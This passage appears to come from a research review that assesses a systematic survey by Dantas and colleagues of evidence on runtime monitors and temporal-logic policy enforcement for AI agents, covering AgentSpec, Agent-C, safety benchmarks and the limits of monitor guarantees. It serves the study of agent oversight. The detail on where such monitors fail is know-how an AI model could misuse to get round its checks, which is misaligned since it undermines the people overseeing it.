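The survey by Dantas and colleagues is the most systematic attempt so far to grade the evidence in this field. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and included 38 studies, following PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews. They then rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine that uses the levels High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim started at High and lost a level for each of these problems that applied: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, tests too far removed from real use, and too little data.

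No claim stayed at High. Two were rated Moderate. The other seven were rated Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, so Dantas and colleagues were fairly generous to start the claims at High.

The two Moderate claims are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 cases, and that models translate English into temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time. Neither claim is about enforcement, and the syntax figure doesn't measure whether the formulas have the right meaning.

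Dantas and colleagues come closest to this comparison with their claim that enforcement with temporal logic reaches 100% conformance in closed domains such as customer service. They base the claim on Agent-C and AgentSpec and rate it Very Low, but the two systems provide different kinds of evidence. AgentSpec's perfect scores came from particular tests on robots and cars, and it fell well short of 100% in Kamath and colleagues' retail tests. Agent-C's 100% follows from a proof, so repeating the experiment should give 100% again unless one of the proof's assumptions fails. The low grade is more relevant to Agent-C's utility, which the proof doesn't cover and which could easily change with another model or kind of task.

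Dantas and colleagues also conclude that runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. That seems too pessimistic for safety properties with exact predicates. If a monitor never allows a call that completes a bad prefix, the whole trace obeys the policy, however many calls it has. But the monitor can't guarantee that the agent will find a permitted way to finish the task.

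The review reports weaknesses in its own method. One person did the original screening. When three of its authors repeated the search in September, they agreed well on what to include, but they found only 13 of the original 38 studies. They also found ten studies that all three would have included and that the first search should have found. In addition, the review lists Agent-C's overhead as not quantified, although Kamath and colleagues give average times per task.

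The review grades the evidence for only two of the five languages in the tables, AgentSpec and Agent-C. The evidence for the other three probably wouldn't earn much better grades. The main results for Quasar and Progent each come from the team that built the language, and Invariant Labs' documentation explains how to write Guardrails rules but doesn't measure how well they work.
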